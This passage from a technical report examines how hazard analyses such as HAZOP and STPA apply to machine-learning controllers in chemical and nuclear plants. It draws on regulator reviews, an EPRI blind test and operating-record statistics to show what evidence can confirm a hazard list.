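The UK regulator first asked Adelard to review its existing rules. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found ONR's safety principles sound, but concluded that the guidance on applying them needed interpretation for machine learning. The 2026 report explains why nobody can show that a hazard list for such a system is complete. Analysts usually predict how each component responds to its inputs and how it can fail, but they cannot do this for most trained models. They may also disagree on what counts as a failure, because the requirements are often too general to define the right output for every input.

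Adelard therefore recommends studying the whole system from several viewpoints, including the operators' tasks, the control structure and the supply chain. The team would then apply guide words to each model of the system, using both HAZOP words such as "more" and "less" and words for typical AI problems, such as data drift or misplaced trust. Adelard does not yet have a full set of these AI words and calls for research to develop one. It also recommends deciding in advance when to repeat the analysis. Neither Japanese summary sets a date or trigger for doing so.

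*Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a broader review commissioned by the Swedish regulator, identifies four main challenges: obtaining good data, validating models carefully, making them explainable and integrating them effectively with operators. These are reasonable requirements for developers but a poor checklist for a hazard study, because an owner could address all four and still overlook hazards that arise during start-up or from a conflict between two controllers.

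According to the review, most machine-learning applications for nuclear operation and maintenance rely on simulated data because plant data are scarce. Data are especially scarce for rare external events, such as earthquakes and floods, and for combinations of them. Researchers have also developed explanation methods mainly for models that classify images and text, so these methods may be of little help to a HAZOP team that wants to know why a controller closed a valve.

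Maruyama argues that general guidelines cannot solve the problem because no formal method can list every hazard. The result therefore depends on the imagination of the people involved, and each field has its own ways of prompting it. Maruyama compares three projects. A machine-tool maker used FMEA and asked what would happen if each function were lost. The developers of a statistical model of human health listed hazards for each group affected, from the people who supplied data to the end users. The refinery team used HAZOP. Maruyama proposes collecting good examples from different fields so that designers can borrow from the project most like their own.

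*Considerations and use cases for AI/ML applications in nuclear power plants* (Kashimata et al., 2024) compares the quality that petrochemical and nuclear plants require and uses the differences to identify points specific to nuclear power.

Maruyama is right that a chemical plant needs a different list from a health service. But an analysis that uses an established method can also miss hazards the method does not cover. Ordinary HAZOP guide words prompt a team to consider "less cooling flow", but not to ask whether the reward includes the liquid level. The machine-tool maker avoided this problem by adding guide words from a general guideline on AI quality to its FMEA.

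Maruyama is less convincing on the refinery, claiming that the HAZOP-based limits remove the hazards that come from the learned component. Maruyama is affiliated with Preferred Networks, which built the Kawasaki system. Adelard is stricter and would rely on such limits only if someone showed that every possible combination of settings within them is safe.

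## Whether simulation and operation have confirmed the findings

ENEOS Materials has run the Yokkaichi controller for more than four years without reporting a problem caused by the model. This is a good sign for the controller, but it is little evidence of whether the 2021 assessment was correct. The listed hazards may never have been real, the safeguards may have stopped them, or the conditions that cause them may not have occurred yet. Confirming a hazard analysis requires separate checks of whether the listed hazards are real, whether the list is complete, and whether the safeguards work.

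### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Are the hazards real? | Is the list complete? | Do the safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes, as far as the simulator matches the plant | May reveal unexpected sequences, but only among the parts the simulator includes | Tests only simulated safeguards |
| Fault injection | Shows whether a given fault causes the predicted harm | Covers only faults that someone chose | Strong evidence if engineers use the real safety equipment |
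| Replay of plant data | Can reveal dangerous commands, but not their effects | Includes past upsets that nobody predicted | Little evidence |
| Advisory running | Can reveal bad advice in current conditions | May bring surprises, but operators reject the oddest settings | Tests the operators' judgement, not closed-loop protection |
| Operating record | Confirms a hazard only if it occurs | One unlisted event proves a gap | Tests only safeguards that had to act |

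Simulation is most useful when a hazard analysis identifies a problem without resolving it. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas applied STPA to a valve that can isolate a steam generator in a nuclear plant. The resulting table lists 16 combinations of conditions. In seven of them, there is a rupture and the other cooling systems are inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. Thomas suggests leaving it open may be best. An engineer could simulate both choices and compare the damage.

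In fault injection, engineers deliberately create a fault, such as a false sensor reading, and observe the effects. The disturbances in RL-STPA are an example. Engineers can also test the safeguards without endangering anyone by connecting the plant's real control and safety equipment to a simulated process.

No number of years without an accident can prove that a hazard list is complete, though a single accident with an unlisted cause is enough to prove that it was not.

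### A blind test on a reactor's cooling system

Another way to test a method is to give analysts a system that has already gone wrong, without telling them what happened. The research institute EPRI did this with a conventional digital controller. Bruce Geddes described the test for EPRI in the NRC meeting transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

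The controller belonged to a system that pumps water into a reactor at high pressure in an emergency. Steam drives a turbine, which drives the pump. An admission valve lets the steam in, and the controller adjusts a second valve, the governor valve, to regulate the turbine's speed. During a routine test, operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself off:

1. The admission valve was closed but leaking, and the leak kept the turbine turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm). The control room display showed water flow but not turbine speed, so the operators did not know.
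2. The controller closes the governor valve and resets only after the turbine has slowed below a set speed. The turbine never slowed that far, so the governor valve stayed open.
3. When the operators pressed the button, the admission valve began to open and the turbine sped up.
4. The controller recognises a start only when it receives an "enable" signal, which a switch sends once the admission valve is 17% open. Before then, it closes the governor valve if the turbine reaches 1,000 rpm, to protect the turbine from leaking steam.
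5. A turbine starting from rest cannot reach 1,000 rpm before the signal arrives. This one had a head start, so it reached 1,000 rpm first, and the controller cut off its steam.

The operators tried two or three times with the same result. Apart from the leak, everything worked as designed, much as in Kletz's accident.

Geddes gave a block diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine at MIT but did not mention the event. About three days later, they returned a list of things that could make the system misbehave. The list included the cause the plant had identified, an enable signal that arrived too late. The plant's remedy was to bypass the switch so that the signal would arrive immediately.

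This is an impressive result, but the published entry, which Thomas (2018) reproduces in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, is less specific than the story suggests. It lists the late signal as a possible cause of opening the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast. In the actual incident, the controller instead closed the valve when the pump needed steam. The entry gives more than a dozen possible causes, but does not include the leak or the 1,000 rpm cut-off. An engineer who read it might well have fixed the switch, but would still have had to work out how a late signal could stop the pump.

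The test also favoured STPA because no ordinary breakdown explained the event, and STPA was designed to find such events. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so a typical plant engineer might not get the same result. Geddes said that fault trees and an FMEA of the design would not have revealed the cause. A fair comparison would need equally skilled teams to apply those methods to the same diagram, also without knowing about the event.

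Members of the committee liked the systematic tables but doubted that the method alone explained how the flaw was found. John Stetkar called STPA "nothing more than a truth table" and pointed out that a person still has to judge every row. He added that designers of diesel generators had learned 50 years earlier to bypass this kind of protection during a start. An experienced engineer might therefore have found the flaw without STPA. Thomas replied that the table was only half of the method, and that its purpose was to guide such engineers so that they missed nothing.

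EPRI's guideline covered six methods, and its analysts did not think any of them was clearly both complete and affordable. They suggested using a fault tree to find which equipment failures matter to the plant, and then STPA to find how the digital system could cause them. Sandia National Laboratories combined the same two methods and passed the result to EPRI for further development and validation.

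### Later trials of STPA

By 2022, engineers at several nuclear utilities had tried STPA on more than a dozen past events. Thomas reported in the NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022), the transcript of a conference session, that all the teams had found the hidden flaws. In one case, a plant had bought two modules from different suppliers so that one mistake would not affect both. Months after the modules went into service, they interacted in a way nobody had tested, because both suppliers had made the same wrong assumption. Engineers who did not know about the event later found the flaw with STPA.

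Thomas removed the details that would identify the plant, so outsiders cannot check this case. Trials of this kind also use only systems known to contain a flaw. To learn how many false alarms a method produces, researchers would have to include systems with a good record and count every item each team listed.

Thomas also cited an evaluation by the aircraft maker Embraer. Of the new hazard analysis's results, 44% overlapped with those of traditional methods, 19% came earlier than they would have with traditional methods, and 37% came only from the new analysis. These percentages cover only the new analysis's results, so they leave out anything that only the traditional methods found. They also do not show how many of the 37% could really happen.

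NuScale, which designs small reactors, compared the safety constraints from its STPA with the written requirements for its protection system. At the functional specification stage, 82 constraints matched no requirement. The number fell to 20 in the detailed design and 15 in the final solution. Those 15 concerned operators, and the company wrote them into its procedures and technical specifications. This is a practical use of STPA, but the requirements would have become more detailed without it, which probably explains part of the fall.

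The NRC has also tried STPA. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops for 59 of its staff. Participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. However, the quality of an STPA depends on the people who carry it out, and the NRC lacked criteria specific enough to judge their competence or their results. An owner who submitted an STPA of a learned controller would face the same lack of criteria.

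At the 2022 session, Alan Wassyng of McMaster University welcomed the trials but saw no experimental evidence that STPA could replace diverse equipment, though he conceded that there was very little experimental evidence for diversity either. When the organisers asked the audience whether hazard analysis could be as effective as diversity, 54% said yes and 46% said no.

Nobody can count the hazards that every team missed, but two independent lists would allow a rough estimate. If one team finds a hazards, another finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

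N = a × b / m

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 60, and together they have found 50, so they probably missed about 10. The formula assumes that one team finding a hazard does not change the other team's chance of finding it. In practice, teams tend to overlook the same things. Thomas cited research on independently written programs whose errors clustered because the programmers had similar training and gaps in experience. The estimate of 10 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

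NuScale would be a good place to try this. In 2022 its independent verification group was doing its own hazard analysis of the protection system, and the engineer who did the original STPA had not seen the results.

### HAZOPs, comparisons and missed accidents

In process plants, researchers have mostly compared the methods with each other rather than with actual events. Rodríguez and Díaz took a published HAZOP of an oil vaporiser from an international standard and analysed the same equipment with STPA. They reduced their table from 81 combinations to 54 because an interlock either acts or does not, and then to 27 by setting aside the cases without the interlock, which were all unsafe. Nine of the remaining rows involved too little oil flow, which can overheat the vaporiser. This agreed with the HAZOP, which had a low-flow alarm as one of its main recommendations.

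Agreement between two methods is mild evidence that a hazard is real. But Rodríguez and Díaz had access to the HAZOP before they began, and they left operators, alarms and maintenance for later work. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) uses case examples to review both methods, along with fault trees and FMEA.

According to Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, many accidents have followed scenarios that nobody thought of in the earlier analysis. They say no HAZOP is certain to be complete, even after much effort. They recommend that teams work only half a day at a time because the meetings are tiring, and note that owners tend to repeat the study every five years because plants change so much.

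When an accident follows a HAZOP, the team may have missed the scenario, the owner may not have acted on a scenario the team listed, or the plant may have changed since the study. Investigators would need the original worksheet to tell these cases apart. To calculate a miss rate, they would also need to know how many listed hazards occurred, as well as how many accidents the team missed.

Pasman and Rogers report that an automated HAZOP program called HAZID produced many scenarios, of which reviewers judged only about 10% to 30% correct and useful. Other developers claimed much better results, but nobody had tested all the programs on the same plant.

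Pasman and Rogers recommend studying near misses and upsets to find scenarios that the HAZOP team overlooked. Operators would be well placed to report them, but they usually know little about their plant's HAZOP and sometimes cannot see it. At a plant with a learned controller, an operator who notices a strange valve movement would then be unable to tell whether the analysts had considered it.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

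Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Record with no dangerous failure | Hours | Upper bound per hour | Roughly one failure every |
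|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days, the first run at Yokkaichi | 840 | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| One continuous year | 8,760 | 0.00034 | 4 months |
| Four continuous years | 35,040 | 0.000086 | 16 months |
| Enough to show HSE's limit for a control system | 300,000 | 0.00001 | 11 years |

The Yokkaichi column stopped for regular maintenance, so it ran for fewer than the 35,040 hours in four years. Even 35,040 hours would be less than an eighth of HSE's limit.

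These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. But a controller that failed dangerously once every four years on average would still have a 37% chance of running for four years without a dangerous failure. One failure in the record raises the upper bound to about 4.7/T, so showing that a controller meets HSE's limit would then take about 474,000 hours.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. For this calculation, a dangerous command is a failure even if an interlock blocks it. An owner who counts only accidents measures the controller and its safeguards together.

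A safeguard needs its own record, based on the number of times it had to act. An interlock that has worked on all 10 demands so far could still fail on up to 26% of future demands (at 95% confidence). Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, as with the trained-range check at Kawasaki. Staff can reach that number sooner by testing the interlock, although a test may not reproduce the conditions of a real emergency.

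### When hours can be added together

Running many controllers at once is the quickest way to collect 300,000 hours. A hundred identical controllers would need 125 days. But their hours can be meaningfully added together only if they all have the same failure rate, which requires the same model, similar plants and similar conditions.

Retraining breaks this assumption. Suppose an owner runs four versions of a model for a year each, with no failures. Their combined hours give an upper bound of 0.000086 failures per hour, but this applies to the average of the four versions, and the fourth could be much worse than the first three. The current version has run for only 8,760 hours, so its own bound is 0.00034, four times as high. Developers can argue that a small update leaves most of the behaviour unchanged, but they need test results to support that. This argument would be difficult to make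 at Kawasaki, where ENEOS planned to change its model often.

A change in conditions has a similar effect even if the model stays the same. A unit that starts up twice a year has eight start-ups in four years. If the controller handled all eight safely, it could still fail in up to 31% of start-ups, and thousands of hours of steady running barely lower that figure. If the staff switched the controller off for every start-up, the record contains no evidence about how it handles them.

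Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, but engineers cannot simply add them to plant hours, because a simulator can share the designers' mistakes. At EPRI's plant, the drawing showed a closed valve, and control engineers assumed that no steam passed through it. A simulator built from that drawing would have started every test with the turbine at rest, and the system would have passed each time. Yokogawa built its simulator from the plant's diagrams and design data, so it could share any errors in them. A few hours of plant operation that contradict the simulator would outweigh thousands of successful simulated runs.

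### What operators would have to publish

A real test would compare hazards predicted in advance with what the plant recorded afterwards. The owner would have to publish the following:

| Record | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The hazard list, dated before closed-loop operation began | Provides the predictions |
| Operating hours for each version of the model, divided by type of operation | Shows which hours can be added together |
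| Every interlock demand, with its cause | Whether predicted hazards occur, and whether the interlock works |
| Every manual takeover, with the operator's reason | Whether operators notice problems and act in time |
| Time spent outside the trained range, and what the controller did there | Whether the range check works and has a safe response |

Someone independent of the project would then sort the events into those on the list, those on the list with a different cause, and those missing from it. If three of a plant's 20 upsets were missing, the analysts would have missed 15%, although with so few events the long-run figure could be as high as 34%. Even this imprecise estimate would be more informative than a statement that the controller had run without problems.

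Researchers have run a comparable test on methods for predicting human error. In a study published by the NRC, teams used different methods to analyse operator actions, and reactor crews carried out those actions in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. In a later US study, also published by the NRC, several teams used each method, so the researchers could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. None of the STPA trials described above reported results in that way.

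The same design would work for a learned controller. Several teams could analyse one controller on a simulated distillation column, some with HAZOP and some with STPA, and list the hazards they find. Other researchers, who had not seen the lists, would then inject faults and record which hazards appeared. The test would not require a plant owner to publish data, but it could not reveal hazards that the simulator left out.

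The closest work on real plants may be at Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers use STPA to organise nuclear plant data and have applied its safety constraints to how plants identify and resolve problems. This work could eventually link operating records to predicted hazards, but it does not concern learned controllers.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a learned controller's hazard list with operating records from any plant. ENEOS Materials could probably still make one for Yokkaichi, because a DCS normally logs alarms, interlock actions and switches to manual control. The company would have to use the hazard list as it stood in January 2022, since a list written today could include events that have happened since.
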